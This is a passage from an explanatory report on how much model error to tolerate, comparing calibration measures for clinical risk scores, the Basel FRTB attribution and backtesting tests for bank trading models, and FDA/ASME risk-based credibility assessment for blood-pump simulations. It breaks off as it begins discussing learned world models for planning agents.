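Their other examples include a version of the Framingham heart-disease score modified by NICE, a British body that issues clinical guidance. Gary Collins and Douglas Altman had tested it on a large group of general-practice patients in the United Kingdom. Over ten years, 6.6% of the women and 8.7% of the men developed cardiovascular disease. The score overestimated the risk, and using it was harmful at thresholds of around 20% or higher. These thresholds are well above the event rate, which is consistent with the simulations.

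A risk model can fail a calibration test and still have positive net benefit. *Development and internal validation of a prediction model for early identification of sepsis-associated acute kidney injury* (2026) reports a Hosmer–Lemeshow p-value of 0.106 on the training patients and 0.0024 on the validation patients. It also reports positive net benefit across all clinically relevant thresholds. The paper attributes the rejection partly to the test's sensitivity to sample size and considers the model adequately calibrated for sorting patients by risk.

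The net benefit is the stronger part of their argument. They describe the test's sensitivity as a problem even in groups of moderate size, but a small p-value from a moderate sample indicates a larger error than the same p-value from a huge one. By Mishra and colleagues' standard, a positive net benefit does not determine whether to recalibrate either. The study also tested a new model that was not yet guiding treatment. Once doctors act on a score, it is harder to audit, because effective treatment lowers the event rate among high-risk patients and makes a good score appear to overestimate risk.

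### One score, many users

Net benefit requires a threshold, and Rousson and Zumbrunn point out that the weights behind that threshold vary from one clinician or patient to another. Hoessly warns that net benefit becomes arbitrary if the threshold does not reflect real harms and benefits. A hospital that publishes a score cannot ask every future user for a threshold.

The best argument for caring about calibration itself is that if the event rate at every predicted risk equals the prediction, using the score has an expected net benefit at least as high as treating everyone or nobody, whatever the threshold. This guarantee holds on average over all patients and can fail within a subgroup. A perfectly calibrated score can also be useless for choosing whom to treat, as it would be if it assigned a risk of 6.6% to all 1,000 patients in the example. Since no real score is exactly calibrated, the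 hospital still has to decide how much miscalibration to accept.

Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, measure the error by the worst loss it could cause any user. They consider every decision with payoffs between 0 and 1, and calculate how much a user who trusts the score would gain if someone first replaced each prediction *p* with the actual event rate *q* at that prediction. The largest such gain is the calibration decision loss. To within a factor of two, it equals the largest value, over all thresholds *μ*, of the average of

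- *q* − *μ*, if *p* is at or below the threshold and *q* is above it
- *μ* − *q*, if *p* is above the threshold and *q* is below it
- zero otherwise.

An error counts only if the threshold lies between the predicted risk and the actual risk. For the score that doubles every risk, the worst threshold is just under 30%, where doctors would treat 300 patients whose actual risk is 15%. The average is then 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045, so the calibration decision loss is between 0.045 and 0.09.

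If a fault costs 100, the model's error of 0.1 percentage points causes a loss of at most 0.1 per shipment, whatever an inspection costs. The loss is largest when an inspection costs just over 1, because the agent then approves the shipment at an expected cost of 1.1 when inspecting it would be slightly cheaper. The designer can compare this maximum loss directly with a tolerance, and it does not grow with the sample size.

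### What the guarantees cost in data

Estimating the worst loss from real patients is difficult. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a perfectly calibrated score whose predictions are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. No two patients share a prediction, so the observed event rate at each prediction is either 0 or 1, and a user with hindsight could replace each prediction with that patient's outcome. The calibration decision loss calculated from the sample is therefore at least 1/9, however many patients there are, even though the true value is zero.

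Grouping similar predictions, as the Hosmer–Lemeshow test does, solves this but introduces rounding errors. Bairaktari and colleagues compare several measures by how fast the estimation error shrinks as the number of patients *T* grows.

| Measure | Protection for users | Estimation error shrinks like | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration decision loss | Any decision | Does not shrink | – |
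| Average gap between *p* and *q*, after grouping | Any decision | 1/*T*^(1/3) | 8 times as much |
| Cutoff calibration error | Order-preserving corrections only | 1/√*T* | 4 times as much |
| Soft-binned calibration decision loss | Any decision | (log *T*)/√*T* | Slightly more than 4 times as much |

Rossellini and co-authors introduced cutoff calibration error in 2025. It gives an upper limit on what a user could gain from any correction that keeps the predictions in the same order. Correcting any of Van Calster and Vickers's four distortions keeps the order, so the measure suits many hospital scores. It can miss the harm when patients with a predicted risk of 30% have events less often than patients with a predicted risk of 20%, because correcting those predictions would change their order.

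Bairaktari and colleagues' own measure, the soft-binned loss, covers these cases too. It randomly rounds each prediction up or down to a multiple of 1/*m*, with probabilities that keep the prediction the same on average. It then calculates roughly the worst loss over thresholds, ignoring errors small enough to come from the rounding. The value of *m* is the power of two that best balances this loss against the rounding error. Users have to round the predictions in a similar way before acting on them, and they could then gain at most four times the measure by switching actions in hindsight. Apart from the logarithm, no measure with this guarantee can have a faster rate.

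Because of the factor of four, a measure of 0.01 with stakes of 100 guarantees only that the loss is at most 4 per case, nearly the price of inspecting a shipment. A designer who knows the threshold will get a tighter answer by checking event rates on either side of it. For example, about 1,200 high-risk patients are enough to estimate an event rate of 15% to within two percentage points. As with an equivalence test, the score should pass only if the whole confidence interval is on the right side of the threshold.

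Scores with more than two outcomes need far more data to calibrate. With seven possible diagnoses for a skin lesion and probabilities in steps of 10 percentage points, there are 8,008 possible predictions, compared with 11 for a yes-or-no outcome. Full calibration would require the actual mix of diagnoses to match the predicted probabilities for each of these predictions, and the data needed grows exponentially with the number of diagnoses. In *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, Zhao and colleagues (2021) require only decision calibration, which means that predictions and reality are indistinguishable to users who choose among a limited number of actions. The loss such a user expects from the predictions then matches the average loss that results, and the data needed grows only polynomially with the numbers of actions and diagnoses. In tests on skin lesions and on ImageNet, a large collection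 of labelled photographs, their recalibration method led to better decisions than existing methods.

However, *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient even when users have only two actions. Correctly predicting a user's loss also does not prove that the user chose well. *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (2025) adds the condition that the predictions give the right average loss for alternative rules the user might have followed. Together, the two conditions limit how much any user could gain by switching to one of those rules.

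All these sample-based guarantees assume that future patients resemble past ones. Hu and Wu also give an algorithm that learns each outcome before making the next prediction. For yes-or-no outcomes, its expected calibration decision loss after *T* predictions is of order (log *T*)/√*T*, even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. With many possible outcomes, the number of rounds needed for full calibration can grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks, according to *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026). Hu and Wu's algorithm needs prompt feedback, which is realistic for deaths in intensive care but not for a ten-year risk of heart disease.

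## Bank trading desks: limits on model error set by regulators

Regulators set numerical limits on the errors of banks' trading models and prescribe what happens when a model exceeds them. Banks therefore have less freedom than a hospital that uses a risk score, which has to choose its own tolerance for miscalibration.

A bank must hold capital, mostly shareholders' money, to absorb losses when the market value of its trading positions falls. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets international minimum standards, which each country writes into its own rules. Under the current standard, known as the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), a bank may use its own risk model to calculate the capital for a trading desk if the model passes two tests. Otherwise it must fall back on a standard formula, which applies prescribed weights to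 the desk's exposures and usually requires more capital. This extra capital is the main cost of deferring to the formula.

Before the financial crisis of 2007–09, supervisors could also move a bank from its own model to a standard formula, but this was hard to do at short notice. The Basel Committee's *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019) explains that the formula took little account of a bank's actual risks, so switching to it could sharply raise the capital requirement. Supervisors also had to approve or reject models for the whole bank. The Committee has since made the formula more sensitive to risk and had supervisors approve models desk by desk, so they can take one desk off its model without a sudden jump in the bank's total requirement.

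### The profit-and-loss attribution test

The bank calculates each desk's daily profit or loss in two ways. The systems that produce its reported results revalue the previous day's closing positions at today's prices, leaving out fees and trades made during the day. The risk model values the same positions with fewer market variables and simpler pricing methods so it runs faster. The attribution test compares the two results over the latest 250 trading days. According to the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, the test aims to determine whether the model's simplifications are material and, if they are, to stop banks from using the model to calculate capital requirements.

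The test uses two measures. The first is a rank correlation, for which the bank ranks the 250 days from worst to best under each calculation and correlates the two sets of ranks. The second is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions from the two calculations.

| Zone | Rank correlation | Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
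| Green | Above 0.80, and | below 0.09 | The desk uses its model |
| Amber | Neither green nor red | Neither green nor red | The desk uses its model, with a surcharge |
| Red | Below 0.70, or | above 0.12 | The desk uses the standard formula |

The measures catch different errors. A model that produced the right set of daily profits and losses but matched them to the wrong days would have a distance of zero and little correlation. A model that halved every profit and loss would have a perfect rank correlation, but its distance would be about 0.16, in the red zone, if the results were normally distributed.

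Both limits and the sample size are fixed, so the test's power does not grow as the bank collects more data. In a standard test of two independent samples of 250, a distance of 0.12 has a p-value of 0.055. If regulators had fixed that p-value instead and used ten years of data, the permitted distance would have shrunk to 0.038. A fixed distance acts much like a statistician's tolerance zone, but the Basel test makes no allowance for sampling error, so a desk whose true distance is near a limit can fall on either side of it by chance.

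The tolerance is also fairly wide. Suppose a risk model understates every gain and loss by 20%. The rank correlation is 1, and if results are normally distributed, the true distance is only about 0.05, so the desk will usually be rated green. The model's estimates of large losses will also be 20% too low, and the bank has to rely on the other test to detect this.

### Backtesting the 99% loss estimate

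Each day the model estimates the 99% value-at-risk, a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. A day with a larger loss is an exception. Backtesting counts the exceptions over 250 days, and an accurate model should average 2.5. A day also counts as an exception if the bank cannot calculate the loss or the estimate, so missing data cannot improve the result.

The bank as a whole is in the green zone with up to four exceptions, the amber zone with five to nine, and the red zone with ten or more. It multiplies its average modelled risk by 1.50 in the green zone, by a factor that rises from 1.70 to 1.92 in the amber zone, and by 2.00 in the red zone, where the supervisor may also forbid the model.

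A single desk has a looser limit and must switch to the standard formula only after more than 12 exceptions to its 99% estimate or more than 30 to its 97.5% estimate. The table is derived from the probabilities in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*. Coverage is the share of days on which the loss stays within the model's 99% estimate.

| True coverage | Average exceptions | Bank is green | Bank is amber | Bank is red | Desk stays within the limit of 12 |
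|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% | nearly 100% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% | 99.8% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% | 96.0% |
| 96% | 10 | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% | 79.5% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% | 51.8% |

An accurate model leaves the green zone about one time in nine, while a model with 98% coverage, which produces exceptions at twice the intended rate, stays green 44% of the time. Starting the amber zone at seven exceptions would cut false alarms to 1.4%, but the model with 98% coverage would then stay green 76% of the time. The Committee rejected a single threshold because none would make both errors rare.

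These probabilities assume that exceptions are independent. The real false-alarm rate may be somewhat higher, because the bank counts exceptions separately for its actual results and for the revaluation of fixed positions, and the larger count applies.

When results are normally distributed, a small shortfall in coverage means a much larger error in loss estimates. A model with 98% coverage instead of 99% gives loss estimates that are 12% too low, and one with 97% coverage gives estimates that are 19% too low. The model that understates everything by 20% therefore has coverage of about 97%. Backtesting would probably detect the problem if the whole bank used this model, but a single desk using it would usually pass both the attribution test and its own backtest.

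### Few observations where the losses are largest

An accurate 99% estimate should fail on only two or three trading days a year. Telling 98% coverage from 99%, with a 5% false-alarm rate and 90% power, takes about five years of daily results. By then the desk's positions will have changed, and probably the model too.

A test that uses every day's result is more likely to detect a flawed model, but it needs a stronger assumption. If results are normally distributed, a test of their variance at the 5% level would detect the model with 98% coverage almost nine times in ten after 250 days. But a normal curve can fit ordinary days well and still badly understate the chance of an extreme loss. The test's extra power comes from data on ordinary days and from the assumption of normality, which is the assumption most in doubt for someone worried about extreme losses.

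Counting exceptions also ignores their size, so a loss just above the estimate counts as much as one ten times larger. The Committee stopped basing capital on value-at-risk partly for this reason. Value-at-risk ignores losses with a probability below 1%, which gave banks an incentive to hold positions that seldom lose money but can lose a great deal. Capital now depends on expected shortfall, the average of the worst 2.5% of losses in a period of market stress. The worst 2.5% of 250 days is about six days, and in most years none of them falls in a crisis. Backtesting still uses value-at-risk, so it does not directly test the figure that determines capital.

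The Committee does not rely on these tests when data are especially scarce. If a market variable has too few observed prices, the bank must leave it out of its expected-shortfall calculation and hold capital against a stress scenario instead. An agent's designer could similarly have the agent defer in rare, high-stakes cases from the start, instead of waiting for evidence that the model is wrong.

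### Graded responses to an alarm

The three backtesting zones date from the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). In the middle zone, then called yellow, the supervisor would normally raise the multiplier unless the bank could prove that its model was fundamentally sound. The Committee wanted banks to explain each exception, and it considered errors in recording positions or calculating volatility potentially the most serious cause. It accepted that "all models involve some amount of approximation" and expected every model to lack precision at times. It also expected some exceptions to be bad luck.

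The multiplier rises roughly in proportion to the apparent error, by about the amount needed to restore 99% coverage. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest a coverage of 98%. On a normal curve, the 99% loss is 1.13 times the 98% loss, and 1.50 × 1.13 gives 1.70, the multiplier for five exceptions. The same calculation gives 1.76, 1.83 and 1.88 for six, seven and eight exceptions, which match the Basel table, and comes within 0.02 of the table for nine and ten. The Committee says it also took account of fat tails (extreme losses that are more common than on a normal curve), but these increases leave almost no margin for them.

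The attribution test originally had no middle zone, so failing it meant an immediate switch to the standard formula. The Committee added the amber zone to avoid large jumps in capital. Its 2018 proposal, the Basel Committee's *Revisions to the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2018), set the surcharge at

0.5 × *a* × (*S* − *M*),

where *S* and *M* are the capital requirements for all green and amber desks under the formula and under the models, and *a* is the amber desks' share of the formula requirement. The surcharge is zero if *M* exceeds *S*. If *S* is 100, *M* is 60 and a fifth of the requirement comes from amber desks, the surcharge is 4. Moving those desks to the formula would add roughly 8, ignoring any loss of diversification, so amber costs about half as much as red.

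A desk in the red zone faces stricter requirements to regain its model than to keep it. It must reach the green zone, not just amber, and must have met the backtesting limits over the past 12 months. This stops a desk whose correlation hovers around 0.70 from switching back and forth between its model and the formula.

Supervisors may also let desks keep using their models while banks update them, if a crisis or a sudden change in market behaviour causes many banks' models to fail at once. Ten exceptions with one cause are weaker evidence of a bad model than ten with separate causes. But the models may be least reliable at such a time, and the Committee reserves this response for the most extraordinary circumstances.

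### The problem of hedged desks

The first version of the attribution test, published in 2016, measured the daily difference between the risk model's result and the full revaluation. The average difference had to be within 10% of the standard deviation of the revalued results, and the variance of the difference could be at most 20% of the variance of those results. Banks had to calculate both ratios each month, and four breaches in 12 months would move a desk to the formula. Banks objected that even well-hedged desks would fail.

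Suppose a desk holds a bond whose value typically moves by €100,000 a day, and the risk model's typical error is €10,000. The variance of the error is 1% of the variance of the results, so the desk passes easily. The desk then bets against a similar bond, and the two positions together typically move by only €10,000 a day. If the model's errors on the two bonds are independent, they combine to about €14,000. The variance of the combined error is now 200% of the variance of the results, so the desk fails.

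KPMG's *A Statistical Study of the Newly Proposed P&L Attribution Tests* (2018) showed that the variance limit contained a hidden condition on correlation. Let *ρ* be the correlation between the two sets of results and *λ* the ratio of the model's standard deviation to that of the revaluation. The variance ratio is then

1 + *λ*² − 2*ρλ*.

The variance ratio is smallest when *λ* = *ρ*, where it equals 1 − *ρ*². A desk therefore needed a correlation of at least 0.894 to keep the ratio below 20%. If we ignore the difference between ordinary and rank correlation, the same formula gives minimum variance ratios of 36% and 51% for today's correlation limits of 0.80 and 0.70.

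The consultancy KPMG also simulated a risk model for government-style bonds of six maturities at four levels of difficulty. Of the 24 cases, 11 passed the 2016 test and 17 passed the 2018 draft. Under the final limits, 20 would have avoided the red zone. But the redesign did not solve the problem of hedging. When KPMG combined three- and seven-year bonds with an opposite position in the five-year bond, the mostly hedged portfolios failed both the old test and the draft, although each bond had passed comfortably on its own. The two-bond desk above would also be in the red zone today, with a rank correlation of about 0.56. *To Hedge or Not to Hedge*, by the consultancy Zanders, still treats hedged portfolios as a problem under the final limits.

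KPMG suggests testing each side of a hedge separately, but acknowledges that the choice of how to split a portfolio would be subjective. A more serious drawback is that separate tests could miss the risk that matters. If a model prices two similar bonds as if they were identical, it may be quite accurate for each one but will show no risk when the desk holds one against the other. All the desk's remaining risk comes from the difference that the model ignores. The diversification benefits that banks had estimated from historical data disappeared in the 2007–09 crisis, so regulators had good reason to be strict about hedges.

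Still, the test does not distinguish dangerous errors from harmless ones. In the two-bond example, the model's errors make the desk look riskier than it is, with typical daily moves of about €17,000 instead of €10,000. The bank would hold too much capital, and the desk would still lose permission to use its model.

### How the Committee chose the limits

The 2018 draft had a narrower amber zone than the final rules. It ran from 0.825 to 0.75 for the correlation and from 0.083 to 0.095 for the distance. The distance can change only in steps of one day in 250, so a desk was amber on distance only if the largest gap was 21, 22 or 23 days. Under the final rules, it is amber from 23 to 30 days.

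Montoro, Spinaci and Georgi, in *The revised P&L attribution test and the suitability of new proposed thresholds*, tried to reconstruct how the Committee had set the limits in its draft, and concluded that it had probably worked from p-values. The draft's distances correspond to p-values of 0.35 and 0.20, but only if the two sets of results are independent. In practice both sets describe the same positions on the same days, so a p-value of 0.20 does not mean that a good model would fail one time in five. Montoro and his colleagues instead derived limits from a description of a good model, including its correlation, its bias and how far it misstates risk, and found the amber zone too narrow. Montoro, a risk manager at Deutsche Bank, explained their argument in a podcast, *Montoro on FRTB thresholds and non-modellable risks*.

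The final rules widened the zone but still list p-values, now 0.264 and 0.055, that assume independence. The second is close to the 5% level that KPMG had recommended, arguing that moving from 20% to 5% would reduce power only slightly for most sizes of error. The 0.12 limit may still be reasonable, but it has to be judged as a distance, by the effect an error of that size would have.

Neither the draft nor the final standard derives the attribution limits from a loss. The Committee says it calibrated the framework as a whole on limited data because banks did not yet have the systems to supply more. Montoro and his colleagues' method makes the tolerance explicit, but someone still has to decide what counts as a good model, and a bank's employees have an interest in a lenient answer. A limit based on a loss would start with the largest capital shortfall a regulator could accept and work back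 to the model error that would cause it. The backtesting multipliers come closer, since they adjust capital by roughly the estimated shortfall.

### The rules in late 2026

The European Union has postponed the framework and may change the tests. In June 2026 the European Commission announced a three-year delay to see how the United States and Britain would apply the same standards (Reuters, *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards*, 2026). The European Banking Authority, an EU regulator, discussed possible changes to the attribution test at a workshop in October and could publish recommendations before the end of the year (Wilkes, *EBA could release FRTB recommendations before year-end*, 2026). In early December the Commission had still not settled its final reforms (Wilkes, *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*, 2026).

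Market-risk experts cited in Wilkes's *PRA struggles to follow Fed's FRTB modelling moves* (2026) say that several minor differences in the American rules together give banks a stronger incentive to use internal models than they have in Britain, where the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the large banks. Still, risk managers cited in Wilkes's *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (2026) expect reforms along American lines to increase the use of models only slightly, and on a limited number of desks.

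There is little evidence on how many real desks would pass. The Committee's 2019 impact study gives no pass rates, because it ignored the results of both desk-level tests and assumed that banks would keep their existing permissions. KPMG's figures come from simulations.

*Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026) reports that two banks already under the new rules, the Bank of Montreal and UBS, chose the standard formula. The attribution test is one possible reason, but banks that use their own models must also pay to maintain them and hold extra capital for variables with too few observed prices. Once the formula became a credible fallback, a bank could decide that qualifying to use its own model was not worth the cost, and use the formula on every desk.

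## Medical simulations: validation scaled to the stakes

The Basel limits are the same for every trading desk, no matter how much an error in its model would cost. Engineers who simulate medical devices follow a standard that bases the amount of checking on what the model is for.

A company that designs a heart pump can simulate the blood flowing through it and send the results to a regulator, along with laboratory, animal and patient evidence. The same simulation can help the company choose between early designs or argue that the finished pump is safe. An error that is harmless in the first use may injure patients in the second. In its 2018 standard V&V 40, *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation*, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) states that a model's credibility should be in proportion to how heavily a decision relies on the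 model and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends a framework of this kind to device makers in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). The guidance covers models built on physics or known mechanisms. It does not apply to standalone machine-learning models (MedTech Intelligence, *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*).

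### From the question to the checks

Goodin and Taskin (2026), in *Establishing the Credibility of Computational Models of Blood Pumps*, and the overview *In silico trials* describe essentially the same process:

1. State the question of interest, which is the decision or concern that the evidence has to settle.
2. State the context of use, meaning what the model will contribute to the answer and what other evidence there will be.
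3. Rate the model influence, which is how much the model contributes relative to that other evidence.
4. Rate the decision consequence, which is how severe the harm from a wrong decision could be.
5. Combine the two ratings into a model risk.
6. Set goals for verification and validation to match the risk, carry out the work, and judge whether the model is credible enough for this use.

Verification checks that the software solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with experiments. The analyst also has to judge applicability, which is how closely those experiments resemble the conditions in which people will rely on the model.

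Goodin and Taskin combine the ratings with a grid, on which 3 is a medium risk and 5 a high one.

| Decision consequence | Low influence | Medium influence | High influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 3 |

### One blood pump, two uses

One of their examples concerns a centrifugal pump from an FDA study in which several groups simulated the same design. The question is whether the pump causes too much haemolysis, the rupture of red blood cells. The simulation calculates the flow and the shear stress on the blood, then estimates the damage as

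*Aτ^βt^α*,

where *τ* is the shear stress, *t* is how long the blood experiences it, and *A*, *β* and *α* are constants fitted to experiments.

In the first use, the pump supports a patient during heart bypass surgery, which lasts up to several hours. The engineers use the simulation to find the two combinations of flow and speed likely to do the most damage. They then measure haemolysis on the bench at both, and at a third condition with low flow. Most of the evidence comes from these measurements, and the main danger is that the engineers test the wrong conditions because the simulation is wrong. A worked example that ASME published in 2026 similarly uses a simulation to identify the worst-case size of a knee implant component for a physical fatigue test.

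In the second use, the pump is an implant that helps a failing heart at flows of 2 to 6 litres per minute and speeds of 2,500 to 3,500 revolutions per minute. The simulation must also predict haemolysis at two extreme conditions where nobody has measured it. The safety judgement at those conditions depends on the simulation alone, so its influence is high. If the pump damages too much blood, the patient may need further surgery, so the consequence is also high, and the model risk is 5.

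Goodin and Taskin describe an acceptance criterion that sets a limit on haemolysis rather than requiring a percentage of agreement between simulation and experiment. The engineers express haemolysis relative to the level with a pump already approved for patients, so the limit is 1. For the high-risk use, they repeat each measurement five times and estimate how uncertainty about the blood's properties, the flow and the speed would affect the simulated result. The haemolysis figures in the example are hypothetical.

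| Condition | Bench measurements | Conclusion for the implanted pump |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Haemolysis is acceptable |
| 2 and 3 | Yes | Haemolysis may exceed the limit, given the uncertainty |
| 4 | No | Acceptable, if the errors are similar to those at condition 1 |
| 5 | No | The simulation is not credible enough to tell |

The simulation is therefore not credible over the pump's whole operating range. As a fallback, Goodin and Taskin suggest animal tests or a measured comparison with a pump already on the market. The company can still use the simulation where it has passed.

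As in an equivalence test, imprecise evidence counts against approval. With five measurements, the upper 95% confidence limit lies about 0.95 standard deviations above their average. Based on the bench data, a pump with an average relative haemolysis of 0.8 would pass only if the standard deviation were below about 0.21.

The weakest step is estimating the error for condition 4, which was not tested, by using the error from condition 1. Engineers can infer from a high risk rating that this step needs care, but not which tested condition resembles condition 4.

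### Thorough checks and large errors

Goodin and Taskin's other example is a simulation of blood flow in the heart's left ventricle after surgeons have attached a pump. It is used to find out whether a given pump speed lets the aortic valve open fully and delivers enough blood. A wrong answer could contribute to blood clots or death, so the consequence is high. But the simulation's influence is low because animal tests and clinical trials will follow, so the risk is medium, a 3 on the grid.

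The researchers checked their software against two flow problems with exact solutions and found errors below 2.4%. They then compared the simulation with six bench experiments. *Design and execution of a verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification plan*, the original report on this model, notes a mismatch between simulation and experiment with the pump off and at 11,000 revolutions per minute. Goodin and Taskin say the model still met or exceeded the goals for a medium-risk use.

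The two findings are compatible because the goals mostly measure how rigorously the researchers check the model, and a rigorous check can still find a large error. Anyone choosing a pump speed near 11,000 still has to decide how large an error is acceptable there.

### Turning the rating into a number

*Use of the FDA nozzle model to illustrate validation techniques* says that deciding whether a model is sufficiently validated is often subjective, and that the permitted gap between simulation and experiment should depend on the model risk. For blood flowing through a nozzle, it suggests comparing that gap with the difference between the simulated shear stress and the stress at which red cells break. The FDA offers a tool based on the same idea, described in *A "Threshold based" Approach to Determining an Acceptance Criterion for Model Validation* (2025). The tool requires a clearly defined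 safety threshold.

Adding costs to this idea shows how much the stakes should matter. Suppose the simulation's errors are normally distributed around zero and an animal test always gives the right answer. The test costs 1, while wrongly approving the pump costs 20 for bypass surgery and 1,000 for an implant. Under Chow's rule, the company can skip the animal test if the chance of exceeding the limit is below 5% for bypass surgery and below 0.1% for an implant. The table gives the largest standard deviation of the simulation's error that meets each condition.

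| Predicted haemolysis (limit 1) | Permitted error for bypass | Permitted error for the implant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.065 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.19 |

Raising the stakes fifty-fold roughly halves the permitted error, while raising the prediction from 0.4 to 0.8 cuts it to a third. A simulation with a typical error of 0.15 is accurate enough for an implant predicted at 0.4 but not for a bypass pump predicted at 0.8. An engineer who set the required accuracy from the risk rating alone would wrongly demand more accuracy for the implant than for the pump.

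The implant figures are also less trustworthy because, like the estimates of extreme trading losses, they depend on the tail of a normal curve, which a handful of bench experiments can't confirm. This is a good reason to demand broader evidence when the stakes are high, even if the calculated tolerance looks generous.

### AI models for drug decisions

In January 2025 the agency extended the approach to AI with draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. It covers AI models used to support decisions about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs and biological products. According to the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe), the draft sets out seven steps, starting with the question of interest and the context of use. The model's risk again combines its influence on the decision with the consequence of a wrong decision.

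Test results are harder to extend to untested cases for a model that has learned patterns from past patients than for a flow simulation. The simulation rests on equations that also hold at untested speeds, although its turbulence and haemolysis formulas may not. There is less reason to expect the learned model to be as accurate for a different kind of patient.

A federal database still listed the FDA document as a draft in late July 2026. That January, the FDA and its European counterpart issued ten joint principles for AI in drug development, which also call for a risk-based approach, according to Al-Faruque (2026), in *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers*. The FDA's commissioner and chief AI officer have since left, making the pace of its AI plans uncertain, according to Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* Tala Fakhouri, whom the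 draft lists as a contact, told Bilodeau it was "unclear now what the leadership and governance structure are" for AI across the agency.

### Would two assessors agree?

People assign the ratings by judgement, so two assessors can set different goals for the same model. On Goodin and Taskin's grid, the risk is 3 if an assessor rates both factors medium and 5 if they rate both high.

Informed reviewers can disagree about the same credibility plan. Two reviewers assessed one project's plan for the *2018-2019 Mid-Term Credibility Plan Review* of the Interagency Modeling and Analysis Group, which brings together US agencies that fund biomedical modelling. They used a checklist other than V&V 40. One judged the plans for documentation insufficient and the plans for sharing the model sufficient, and the other judged the reverse. Both judged the plan for independent review sufficient. This one case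 is not enough to tell how often reviewers disagree, least of all under V&V 40.

The grid can also misrank risks even when everyone agrees on the ratings. Suppose the influence rating stands for the chance that an error in the model leads to a wrong decision, and the consequence rating for the loss that follows. The expected loss is the chance multiplied by the loss, but the grid in effect adds the ratings. Adding them ranks expected losses correctly only if one step up on either scale multiplies the expected loss by the same factor. If a step in influence triples the chance and a step in consequence multiplies the loss by 30, a model with low influence on a high-consequence decision has 100 times the expected loss of a model with high influence on a low-consequence one, even though both score 3.

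### The expected value of improving a model

Health economists have a calculation that could replace the ratings. In *Managing structural uncertainty in health economic decision models*, Strong, Oakley and Chilcott (2012) represent a model's errors by discrepancy terms. In *When is a model good enough?*, Strong and Oakley (2014) use such terms to estimate what a better model would be worth.

The analyst splits the model into smaller functions and adds a discrepancy term to each for the difference between that function's output and the true value. For the blood pump, one term could cover the shear stress and another the haemolysis formula. An error in the stress carries through to the damage estimate. If *β* were 2, for example, underestimating the stress by 10% would mean underestimating the damage by 19%.

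The analyst then assigns a probability distribution to the discrepancies, written together as *δ*. Let *L*(*a*, *δ*) be the expected loss of action *a* if the discrepancies are *δ*. The value of learning them is

min over *a* of E[*L*(*a*, *δ*)] − E[min over *a* of *L*(*a*, *δ*)].

The first part is the expected loss if the decision-maker chooses now, and the second is the expected loss if the decision-maker learns the discrepancies before choosing. Strong and Oakley interpret the difference loosely as an upper limit on the expected value of improving the model, since a better model would usually remove only part of the error.

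For the shipments, suppose the designer thinks there is a 10% chance that the true fault rate is 8% instead of the model's 1%. With damage of 100 and an inspection price of 5, approving has an expected loss of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.7, so the agent approves. If it knew the true rate, it would approve at 1% and ask for an inspection at 8%, for an expected loss of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. Learning the true rate is therefore worth 0.3 per shipment, or 3,000 over 10,000 shipments. If the true rate could only be between 0.5% and 2%, learning it would be worth nothing, because the agent would approve at any rate in that range.

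This calculation depends directly on the stakes. If the damage is 300, approving has an expected loss of 5.1 and asking has a loss of 5, so the agent would ask. Knowing the true rate would reduce the expected loss to 3.2, so the discrepancy is worth 1.8 per shipment, six times as much as before.

Assessors can still disagree, but they can see whether their disagreement changes the decision. At a damage of 100, the value of learning the discrepancy is 3 times the probability of the 8% rate, as long as approving remains the default. If improving the model costs 1 per shipment, an assessor who puts that probability at 10% and one who puts it at 20% will both decline to improve it. They would choose differently only if their estimates fell on opposite sides of one third. This is an advantage over the grid, where moving one rating by a step always changes the score.

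The drawback is that someone has to estimate how wrong the model might be. An overconfident analyst who gives the discrepancies too narrow a range will calculate that improving the model is worth nothing, however high the stakes. V&V 40's two ratings don't depend on confidence in the model, so an implanted pump whose safety assessment relies on a simulation scores 5 even if every engineer involved believes the simulation is accurate.

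## Learned world models: errors that do and do not affect a plan

Engineers choose the conditions under which they test a blood-pump simulation, and the simulation supports a handful of decisions. A robot that plans with a learned model may make thousands of decisions in a row, and its own choices determine which of the model's predictions it relies on. A small error can therefore build up over many steps or make no difference.

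A world model predicts what will happen if an agent takes a given action. It takes in the action and the current state, such as the positions of a robot and the boxes around it, and outputs probabilities for the next state and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. The agent learns the model from experience. To plan, it runs the model forward for many candidate sequences of actions, adds up the predicted rewards for each, and starts carrying out the sequence with the highest total. Many agents replan every few steps.

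A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of a reward for each step of delay. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of the rewards that follow:

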